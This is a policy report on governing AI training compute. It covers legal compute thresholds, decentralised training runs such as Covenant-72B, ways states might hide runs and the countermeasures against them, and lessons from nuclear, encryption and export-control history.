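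The value of a lasting lead depends on the danger. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their better models for defence, for example to find software flaws before attackers with weaker models do. This may work less well in biology, because even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a weaker one. A lead also shrinks if an ability has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute has barely improved them since.

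### Thresholds written into law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) towards the total. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses 10^26, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

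Suppose lawmakers set a limit of 10^25 FLOP because they fear what a model trained with that much compute can do. With a halving time of 8 months, a developer could build an equally able model two years later with 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP, or with 10^23 at Epoch AI's rate. To keep addressing the same danger, lawmakers would have to keep lowering the limit, and it would soon apply to universities and small companies. DeepSeek's V3, at 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, was already well below the European limit in December 2024.

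Other experts want to raise the limit because, as leading companies use more compute, a fixed threshold covers more models that are no longer near the frontier. Ansari notes that Erben and co-authors recommend raising the European limit to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly. The European Commission can change the number, but the Act has no formula for doing so. Raising the limit makes sense if the law is meant to cover the few most capable models of the day, but the limit has to fall if the law is meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, so no single threshold can serve both purposes.

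The case for a fixed compute threshold is mostly practical. Developers can calculate their compute before a run begins, but they can test for dangerous abilities only once a model exists. A fixed threshold is also hard to dispute and spares nearly all small developers the paperwork. However, the law still relies on developers to report their own figures, and none of the existing regimes has an independent way to check them.

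Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, thinks compute thresholds are shortsighted. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her argument that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. A well-made small model can be more dangerous than a wasteful large one. Data from Mertens and colleagues support her claim that the relationship is unstable, since even models from the same company differ more than 40-fold in how efficiently they turn compute into performance. Hooker also objects that thresholds ignore what people do with a model after training.

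Ansari, citing Pistillo and Villalobos, lists four ways developers can get around a compute threshold. They can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model that is already trained, or use more compute when running the model. A rule that adds up all the training compute behind a model, as California's partly does, would help with the first three but not the last, which requires no extra training compute.

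Ansari concludes that compute thresholds are useful for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but that regulators also need tests of ability and checks after release. This is a sensible use of a crude measure. Hardware enforcement would rely on thresholds much more heavily, because it would allow or block a run based on its compute alone.

Another response is to slow algorithmic progress. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments that wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well as chips. Inspectors might track leading researchers and interview them regularly, which is conceivable because there are relatively few of them. Barnett acknowledges that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that AI able to do the research would make such rules far less effective. A published method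 is also almost impossible to take back. If progress continued until a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model, compute limits would no longer work.

### Whether data could be a control point

Better data accounts for much of the progress, but it is too late for a government to restrict ordinary text instead of compute. Anyone can download both of the datasets in Patel and Han's experiment. The 2019 dataset had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The 2025 dataset came from scrapes of the whole internet, filtered by a trained classifier for the pages most likely to improve a model. Patel and Han point out that most of these datasets are selections from the same public archive, Common Crawl, so the gains from better filtering will eventually run out. That would slow progress for everyone without giving a regulator anything to control.

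Data that companies make to order is more promising. Leading developers now pay for worked examples by experts and for simulated tasks on which a model can practise by trial and error. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on such data, and that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. A government could require suppliers to identify their customers, much as it might require cloud companies to do. But a customer can copy the data, a spy can steal it, and a hostile state could pay its own experts to produce more.

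Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that shortages of such data would slow rapid AI progress but not stop it. The paper considers the worry that automating most work would take millions of recorded examples of every job, which might take years or decades to collect. If the paper is right, control over data could at best add to the delay from chip controls.

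Developers also use models to produce synthetic training data for other models, both to supplement human text and for distillation, which can greatly reduce the compute needed for training. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's ability and took 3% as much compute to train. The 3% figure understates the total because it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation therefore contributes mainly to the access effect. It helps followers catch up with less compute, but it doesn't by itself take anyone past the best existing model.

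This means that restricting access to leading models could be a form of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can close accounts that they suspect of distillation, and Anthropic has reportedly cut off OpenAI's employees from its model Claude. Such measures can work against a customer who gives a real name, but they are less effective against someone who spreads requests over thousands of accounts, because a request for a worked solution looks the same whether a student or a rival laboratory sends it. Nobody can cut off a developer that distills an open-weight model running on its own chips.

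### Open weights and home computers

Open-weight models spread an ability faster than cheap training does, because the user doesn't have to train anything. Epoch AI found in early 2026 that open-weight models lagged the leading models by four months on average, slightly longer than in October 2025 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). In hacking, the lag was six to seven months by October 2026, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*).

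The real lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But some people who run private tests use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting can make those models look worse than they are.

The largest open-weight models are too big for a home computer. Barnett puts the weights of the top ones at around 1 terabyte. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone takes 13 of them, a number that a small company could afford to buy or rent. In 2025, Epoch AI found that one gaming card costing under $2,500 could run smaller models as good as the best in the world 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that small models are more likely to be tuned for particular tests, so the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer.

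Chip controls can do little about models that run on gaming cards, because a rule covering those cards would apply to millions of households. This gap matters less if a dangerous ability requires a model much too large for a gaming card, but current evidence suggests that the size requirement would offer protection for only about a year.

### What extra computing adds after training

A user can also get better results from a model by using more compute to run it. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, are the most important example. Epoch AI cites an estimate that, on some science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models performed as well as ordinary models trained with roughly ten times the compute, although the reasoning models cost considerably more to run.

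Simply trying again helps too. In the comparison described earlier, DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve about 7% of the tasks that GPT-5.5 solves half the time. If each attempt were independent and the user could recognise a correct answer, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be:

1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 52%

Real attempts aren't independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the true figure would be lower. Repeated attempts also help only where checking is easy. Software attacks often meet that condition, since an attacker can see whether the attack worked. They can also be cheap, as in research Scher cites where AI models produced working exploits for an average of about $24 each.

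In Ansari's example, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute when it runs, which is below every legal threshold mentioned above. But if the extra inference takes thousands of chips, it has to happen in a large data centre, which inspectors might already be monitoring. Heavy use of inference therefore weakens thresholds more than it weakens controls on large groups of chips.

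Regulators could also directly supervise how models are run. Ansari rates 20 ways of doing so, such as monitoring requests or checking which model a company is running, and finds that large providers already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. These methods work when the provider cooperates and the user has only modest skill. None is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and anyone who has the weights can train the safeguards away, as the Llama 2 experiment showed.

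### Why nobody can recall released weights

A terabyte of model weights fits on a portable drive. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, the developer can't control the copies. Pilz and colleagues call this irreversible proliferation. They contrast it with access over the internet, where the developer keeps the weights and can add safeguards or close an account at any time. If only a few people have the weights, the police might seize every known copy, but they couldn't be sure that nobody had made another.

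The same problem arises with a model that its developer never meant to release. Training a frontier model leaves copies of the weights on many chips, along with saved versions from earlier in the run. Barnett notes that even tamper-proof records of the whole run might not prove that no copies remain, because someone with access to the hardware could extract the weights through physical side effects of the computation, and the developer could do this more easily than any outsider. A government that deleted a dangerous model would have no way to prove it to a rival.

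Barnett therefore wants governments to act before training, when a project still needs tens of thousands of chips. If a dangerous model existed, governments would have to watch every group of chips large enough to run it, and a handful of chips may be enough.

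## Demonstrations of training on scattered computers

Governments can act before training only if they find the project in time. A building with 29,000 AI chips is hard to hide, and until recently developers had to keep their chips close together to train a frontier model. Since 2024, several groups have trained language models on chips in different cities or on different continents, joined by ordinary internet connections. If this decentralised training works at frontier scale, a regulator who watches only large data centres could miss a large run.

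### One exchange every 500 steps

In the simplest way of sharing the work, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different text. A single training step works as follows:

1. Each group processes a batch of text and calculates how to change every weight so that the model predicts that text better.
2. The groups send each other their proposed changes and average them.
3. Every group applies the average, which makes all the copies identical again.

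Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* says that chips in a data centre update each other several times a second, which requires extremely fast links. No group of chips can start the next step until this exchange is over. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 this way over typical home connections would take 5,000 years.

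DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then shares only the total change. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so averaging their changes gives a slightly worse model than constant exchange would. The researchers found that performance fell only slightly with as many as 500 steps between exchanges. Their largest model had 400 million weights. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) extended the method to 1.1 billion.

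Suppose several sites train a model with 10 billion weights. If each proposed change takes up 4 bytes, a site sends 40 gigabytes (GB) per exchange. Over 500 steps it sends:

exchanging every step: 500 × 40 GB = 20,000 GB

exchanging once: 1 × 40 GB = 40 GB

At 500 megabits per second, sending 40 GB takes about 11 minutes. If a step takes 23 seconds to compute, a site that exchanges data after every step spends less than 4% of its time computing. A site that exchanges every 500 steps computes for over three hours between exchanges, which is about 95% of its time. Rounding each change to one byte cuts the traffic by another factor of four.

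This is also a problem for the proposed limits on links between chips, as MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* acknowledges.

### From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B

Over 42 days in late 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, the first model with 10 billion weights trained on scattered computers. Thirty contributors supplied chips on three continents. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a cautious version of DiLoCo in which the sites exchanged changes to the weights every 100 steps and sent each change as a single byte, which cut traffic by a factor of 400. The chips spent 96% of their time computing when all sites were in the United States and 83% when they were spread around the world.

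Prime Intellect's next project, INTELLECT-2, used more than 800 scattered machines for a later stage of training, which uses trial and error to improve a finished model's reasoning. This stage suits slow connections because each machine can work on its own attempts and needs only occasional updates to the weights. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, cite tests in which the trained model seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they can't tell whether the scattered training was to blame.

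The largest completed run on public record is Covenant-72B, from March 2026, in which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants contributed at any one time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, and a blockchain recorded who had done useful work. Each site sent only the largest changes to the weights, heavily rounded, so an exchange took 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of computing.

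Two later runs tried a different approach, in which each machine holds only a slice of the model and passes its results to the machine with the next slice. The company Macrocosmos used it to train Orion-100B, a model with 100 billion weights. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, calls this the largest run of its kind, but that refers to the size of the model. Macrocosmos only wanted to test the system, so it stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of the number used for Covenant-72B. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, July 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, a complete 40-day run mostly on consumer graphics cards.

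| Run | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips | Connections | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s | 0.5–4 gigabits per second | 83–96% of time spent computing |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 160 B200s | 0.5 gigabits per second down, 0.11 up | 94.5% of time spent computing |
| Orion-100B (mid-2026) | 100 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 48 A100s | About 1.3 gigabits per second down, 0.9 up | About 65% of data-centre speed |
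| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer cards | Home internet | 63% of data-centre efficiency |

The efficiency figures aren't directly comparable. A chip that computes 94.5% of the time may still contribute less to training per operation than it would in a data centre, because the copies of the model diverge.

Test results give a better idea of quality. Lidin and colleagues tested several models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects in which guessing scores 25%. INTELLECT-1 scored 33%. Consilience, a 40-billion-weight model from the start-up Nous Research, scored 24% after training on 1.2 trillion tokens. Covenant-72B scored 67%, slightly more than the 66% scored by Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text.

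Covenant-72B's result doesn't show that scattered training is as efficient as ordinary training. Lidin and colleagues point out that the models used different data and training recipes, and Covenant-72B could be trained on better-filtered text than Llama 2, which came out in 2023. Covenant-72B also did worse than Llama 2 70B on several other tests. *ImportAI 449*, an issue of the newsletter Import AI, describes it as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

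### The distance to the frontier

Training Covenant-72B took about a thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4, the model with the largest training run on public record, and only a seventh of the compute used for DeepSeek's V3.

Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had recently grown fivefold a year. If both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up around the middle of 2031. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, because it thinks decentralised projects will run short of chips well before they run out of ways to save bandwidth.

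Epoch AI looked at two precedents to estimate how many chips such projects could gather. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins on their own computers, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. In 100 days that would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly what it took to train GPT-4. The computers that run Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, which would pay for an AI site capable of a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold.

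The lower figure seems too high for the largest network, Templar, which is behind Covenant-72B and already had more than a third of Folding@home's peak speed when Epoch AI wrote. Kryś and colleagues also warn that protein simulation and AI training differ so much that their operation counts aren't directly comparable. The Bitcoin comparison depends on a financial reward, and nobody knows whether a collectively owned model could earn enough to provide one.

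Recent growth has been slower than the long trend. The largest run grew eightfold in the 16 months from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, and the two later runs in the table were smaller. That growth, slightly less than fivefold a year, only keeps pace with the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a new trend, but they are a reason not to assume the old one will continue.

Adding sites also wastes compute. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the training compute, so the developer needs 1.5 times as much for the same result. If every further eightfold increase cost as much again, a run on 10,000 sites would need:

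1.5^(log₈ 10,000) ≈ 6 times the compute

The 10^26 run from the earlier example would then need 174,000 H100s instead of 29,000 to finish in 100 days. This estimate extrapolates a long way from eight sites, and better methods may reduce the loss of efficiency. Decentralised training makes a project harder to see from above, but it requires more chips.

### Volunteers on home machines

Pluralis-8B is the best evidence that volunteers can train a language model at home. Training continued as contributors' machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. At the same speed, however, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than 400 years. With a hundred times as many machines, it would still take over four years, even if speed increased in proportion to the number of machines.

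Chip purchases and power use reveal almost nothing in this case, since a gaming card in a bedroom looks the same whatever it is doing. The people involved are easy to find, because a project that needs thousands of strangers has to advertise. Pluralis also ran the server that admitted new machines, so a government could have told the company to stop. Kryś and colleagues worry about future networks with no such central point, where nobody could switch off a dangerous model. No training project had fully removed the central point when they wrote in 2025, although some developers were trying to.

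Covenant-72B was open to anyone in principle, but it was somewhere between a volunteer project and a commercial one. Cruz estimates that renting the eight B200s each participant needed cost about $50 an hour, which is too much for most hobbyists.

### A company with several data centres

Large companies have the most immediate use for these methods, because it is hard to get several gigawatts of power in one place. OpenAI and Google have already trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 across more than one data centre, according to Kryś and colleagues, though neither company has said how far apart the sites were.

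Google DeepMind went further in April 2026. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Each site could keep training when another failed. In a separate comparison, models trained with this method averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% with ordinary training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) finds similar results for several sizes and types of model, and no harm to later stages of training.

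Training on scattered computers seems feasible at frontier scale. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch expects companies to build larger single sites first.

A regulator loses little oversight when a company splits a training run across several large data centres, because each site still draws a great deal of power and the company is known and buys its chips in bulk. Laws that set a threshold in FLOP already apply to the whole run, wherever the chips are. But an inspector who checks one building at a time could conclude that each is too small for a forbidden run, so rules about data centres have to apply to the combined computing capacity of sites that work together.

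Cloud customers are harder to track because they can rent from several companies at once. Ansari notes that software that recognises AI training becomes less accurate when the work is split between providers. Detecting split training would probably require providers to share customer information, which they have commercial reasons not to do.

### A state that wants to hide a run

No public run tests whether a state could train a frontier model in secret. Anyone could follow the progress of INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B on public dashboards. These runs show that training can work over slow connections, but not that anyone could hide thousands of chips, their suppliers and their technicians for months.

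The evidence on secrecy therefore comes from modelling. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a well-funded developer who keeps every site below the strictest proposed registration limit. A training run could exceed 10^25 FLOP within two years on hardware worth about $31 million, and 10^26 FLOP on hardware worth about $3.8 billion. But the larger run would waste so much compute that its model would be only about as good as one trained efficiently in a data centre with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

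These figures are uncertain because Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extrapolated them to as many as 250 times that number. The two-year period also assumes that a treaty has slowed AI progress everywhere. Rahman calculates that at today's pace, a run longer than about four and a half months would be outperformed by a later one with better chips and methods.

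Cost alone is unlikely to stop a government from training across scattered data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a training run split among 20 data centres and argues that even a 30% penalty would be well within a state's budget. It concludes that inspectors would have to monitor much smaller data centres.

A scattered training run can still be detected mainly through its supply of chips and its staff. It needs more chips than an ordinary run, so Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain useful. It also needs people to install and repair equipment at many sites, and any of them could disclose the run. Power use is much less revealing because no single site stands out. Network traffic is also a poor clue because nearly all of it is encrypted.

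### Lower limits and what they cost other people

MIRI has proposed an international agreement that would require owners to register any cluster with more computing speed than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes adding a limit on memory, because memory determines how large a model each site can hold. The post says this change would nearly double an evader's costs. Rahman's paper, published a month later, puts the cost increase at roughly 50% for a training run of 10^25 FLOP and finds that the evader would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality.

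Rahman also rates the main countermeasures by how well they would work and how much they would burden everyone else:

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
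| Monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |

These are one researcher's judgements, and nobody has tested the measures on a hidden run. Still, MIRI's claim that an evader would be "highly unlikely" to keep such an operation secret looks too confident when the evader is a state, because no measure rates better than medium against one. Several measures together should work better than any alone.

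Whistleblower rewards are the easiest to introduce because they need no new hardware. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that would pay people who report export violations. Rahman suggests a similar programme for forbidden training runs. An American reward would have less effect on a technician in a country that punishes informers.

The registry would first have to find the chips, which would be fairly simple for those owned by the five companies with most of the world's AI compute. But everyone else together had nearly 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the 174,000 in the example above are only 3% of that.

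The proposed limit of sixteen H100s, which cost about $400,000, would exempt home computers, research workstations and a single server with eight chips, but it would cover many universities and small companies. Rahman calls the burden low, which is reasonable if it only means filling in a form once. But MIRI's agreement would also have officials monitor what registered clusters do, and a drug company might object strongly to that.

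The limit probably couldn't stay at 16, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Barnett acknowledges that lowering it would make tracking harder and more intrusive. Officials would have to register gaming computers in people's homes to cover the machines that trained Pluralis-8B.

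## Historical attempts to control dual-use technology

Nobody has yet tried to stop a determined government from training a forbidden AI model, but governments have spent decades trying to control other dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. Some of these attempts failed, but others worked much better than their designers expected, which suggests that states and criminals do not always ignore controls.

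### Counting nuclear material

The strongest controls cover plutonium and enriched uranium. Every nuclear weapon needs one or the other, and getting this material is the hardest step in making a bomb (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Civilian nuclear power uses much of the same equipment as weapons programs. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for a reactor can be rearranged to enrich it for a weapon.

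Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, nearly all countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they keep this promise, mainly through bookkeeping. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), each state must run its own system of accounts for nuclear material. For each part of a plant, the basic sum is:

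missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 30 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If inspectors find only 102 kg, 8 kg is missing. The IAEA calls that amount a "significant quantity", its estimate of how much is needed for one bomb. Critics think 1 to 4 kg could be enough.

Inspectors usually check the records every one, three or 12 months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. They weigh many containers roughly, to catch anyone who has emptied a few, and test a random sample precisely, to catch anyone who has taken a little from each. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for at least a 90% chance of detecting a diversion. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits. The IAEA says these safeguards cover more than 1,300 facilities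 and other locations, and that inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021. Baker puts the verification budget for 2022 at about $150 million, which would buy about 6,000 H100s.

In about 50 years, no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under full safeguards. AI chips should be even easier to count than nuclear material, because they are separate items that can carry serial numbers. If a plant handles 4 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 0.5%, its records can be off by 20 kg.

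It is hard to decide how many chips are too many. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the nuclear policy scholar Ankit Panda points out that physics largely fixes the amount of material a bomb needs, whereas the compute needed for a dangerous AI system also depends on data, training methods and design. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of progress, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 100 in two years. An equivalent drop for plutonium would cut the significant quantity from 8 kg to 80 grams.

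### Fewer nuclear states than forecast

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). A secret study by his defence secretary had named eight more countries that might acquire nuclear weapons within ten years. Only four of the eight ever built one: China, India, Israel and South Africa. South Africa later dismantled its weapons, and nine countries have them today. Brookings' *Predicting Proliferation* finds that most forecasts were too pessimistic, and that independent experts overestimated the spread more than intelligence agencies did.

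Controls explain only part of why most countries don't have nuclear weapons. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues that most countries weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against the bomb. About two dozen still keep some of the means to build one. American and Soviet promises of protection made a bomb less useful to their allies, while export controls, sanctions and the threat of air strikes made getting one harder and riskier. Over time, a norm also developed against having one.

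The record therefore suggests that not everyone ignores controls, but it doesn't show that controls alone can stop a country that badly wants a weapon. AI is also much harder to give up than nuclear weapons, because almost every business can use AI, while a country can have a modern economy without nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that even one old bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality, so developers always have a reason to make it a little better. It concedes that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its first owner a lasting advantage.

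AI Frontiers also argues that AI has no input as easy to withhold as enriched uranium or plutonium. This is right about finished models but less convincing about new chips. Many countries have uranium ore, and Pakistan and North Korea have learned to enrich it, but no country makes the most advanced chips without foreign machines. Chips become hard to control once manufacturers have sold millions of them.

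The nuclear system also largely exempts the countries that matter most. The IAEA inspects only selected facilities that the five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty have volunteered, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. A ban on superintelligence would have to bind the United States and China first, so a better precedent is the treaties in which Washington and Moscow limited their own missiles. Baker finds only one accusation of serious secret cheating under the three treaties that had extensive inspections, an American charge that Russia had developed a banned missile.

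### Iraq, the Khan network and North Korea

Iraq came close to building a nuclear bomb while it was under IAEA inspection. It worked in secret buildings next to the ones it had declared, and inspectors discovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The rules of the time covered declared facilities. The negotiators who wrote them had assumed that intelligence agencies would find any others, and that few countries could build a complete secret supply chain. A registry of data centres would have the same gap, because it covers only the sites that inspectors know about.

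The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit almost any location in a country, with some qualifications. About 140 states have accepted it. Even in those states, proving that nothing is hidden takes a long time. At the end of 2021, the IAEA was still working to establish this in 60 of 132 countries.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's enrichment programme, showed that private traders can spread nuclear technology. From the 1980s, his network sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea through front companies in several countries. A Malaysian factory made parts for Libya, though its owner denied wrongdoing. In 2003 Western governments intercepted a shipment bound for Libya, which gave up its nuclear weapons programme soon afterwards.

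A.Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network resembled today's alleged chip smuggling, including its use of middlemen in Southeast Asia, but its customers were governments. No criminal or terrorist group is known to have built a nuclear weapon, probably because enriching uranium takes a large plant and years of work. Training a frontier model takes a similar effort, but a group that stole a trained model could run it without that effort.

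Soon after North Korea accepted safeguards in 1992, inspectors found that it had processed more plutonium than it had admitted. Years of diplomacy failed to stop the programme. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. If a chip reported a forbidden training run, other governments would face the same problem of deciding how to respond.

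Inspectors can also lose access altogether. The IAEA hasn't been able to enter key Iranian sites since Israel and the United States attacked them in June 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Its director, Rafael Grossi, said in June 2026 that inspections were "going to happen", according to Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026). In October, he was still urging Iran at the UN Security Council to let the inspectors in.

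### Why enrichment leaves dust and computation doesn't

Work with uranium or plutonium scatters microscopic particles that are very hard to clean up, which gives nuclear inspectors an advantage that no AI inspector will have. Wagman's *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin* describes how inspectors wipe surfaces with a cotton cloth 10 cm square. They first swipe their own clothes so that the laboratory can rule out particles they brought with them. The laboratory can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of nuclear material and determine its type and age. The IAEA used this method to find man-made uranium at three undeclared sites in Iran, and Iran struggled to explain how it got there.

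A data centre's heat is visible from outside while the chips are running, but it looks much the same whether they are training a forbidden model or forecasting the weather. The heat disappears when the run ends, and although the model's weights remain, the owner can move them to another building in minutes and erase the originals. Wear on a chip might show that it was used heavily, but would not reveal what it was used for.

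An AI inspector therefore can't rely on finding evidence after a computation ends. Someone or something has to record the computation while it runs, which is why proposals for an AI version of the IAEA depend heavily on chips that sign reports.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how badly a ban can fail when nobody can check compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the convention has no formal verification and describes it as "notoriously violated". The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme. Biological agents resemble model weights more than chips, since a laboratory can grow a large supply from a tiny sample.

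### Encryption software

Strong encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. In the early 1990s, American law treated it as a weapon, and companies needed a licence to export it. The government wanted to keep it from foreign states and criminals so that it could go on reading their messages.

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that let anyone with a home computer encrypt email. Copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case without charging him. Charging him by then would not have made the program any less available.

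Companies that obeyed the rules sold weaker versions abroad, often with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, used a purpose-built machine that cost under $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours. A 40-bit key has 2^16, or 65,536, times fewer possibilities, so the same machine would have needed about:

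56 hours ÷ 65,536 ≈ 3 seconds

The US government dropped most of its restrictions on encryption exports in 2000. They had probably delayed ordinary people's use of strong encryption, because most people use whatever their commercial software comes with. But they did little to stop foreign governments or careful criminals, who could download PGP. This is the best historical support for the objection that rule-breakers ignore rules. It applies directly to open-weight models and published training methods, but much less to chips, which can't be downloaded.

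### The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993, failed in a different way. It encrypted telephone calls with a secret method from the National Security Agency. The government kept a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen in.

The Clipper chip was voluntary, and customers saw no reason to pay for encryption that the government could undo when they could get encryption without that drawback. Foreign buyers had even less reason to trust it. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze also showed that users could defeat the government's access and still use the encryption. The project had ended by 1996, and copying had little to do with its failure.

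Like Clipper, a licence built into an AI chip would raise the question of who holds the keys, and buyers outside the United States would probably react much as they did then. But they would have fewer alternatives. Someone who rejected Clipper could use free software, while someone who rejects a controlled Nvidia chip needs another chip about as good. Huawei's chips are the main alternative, and they are weaker and in short supply. If they improve enough, an American chip with a government key could fail for the same reasons as Clipper.

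### CoCom and the quiet submarines

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). It kept lists of weapons, nuclear items and dual-use technology, including computers and machine tools. Members made decisions by informal consensus and enforced the lists unevenly. President Kennedy told reporters at a 1963 news conference that there was "pressure always to dilute this list", because many allies depended on trade.

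The best-known breach involved machines for making ship propellers. A propeller with slight flaws makes noise that gives a submarine away, and the Soviet Union lacked machines that could shape large ones precisely enough. In 1980 Soviet buyers approached a Japanese trading company, which put them in touch with Toshiba Machine. That firm supplied the milling machines and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg supplied the computerised controls. Both companies violated the CoCom rules.

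Kazuo Kumagai, an employee of the trading company, reported the sale to CoCom in 1985, after the machines had been in use for some time. Customs officers had not uncovered it. Japanese police arrested two Toshiba Machine executives in 1987, and the US Congress imposed trade sanctions on both companies, but neither action got the machines back.

The sale only partly explains why Soviet submarines became much quieter, since the Soviet navy had already begun to launch quieter ones in the late 1970s. A regulator of AI chips can learn more from how the sale happened and how it was discovered. The machines reached the Soviet Union through reputable companies in allied countries, and an insider exposed the sale.

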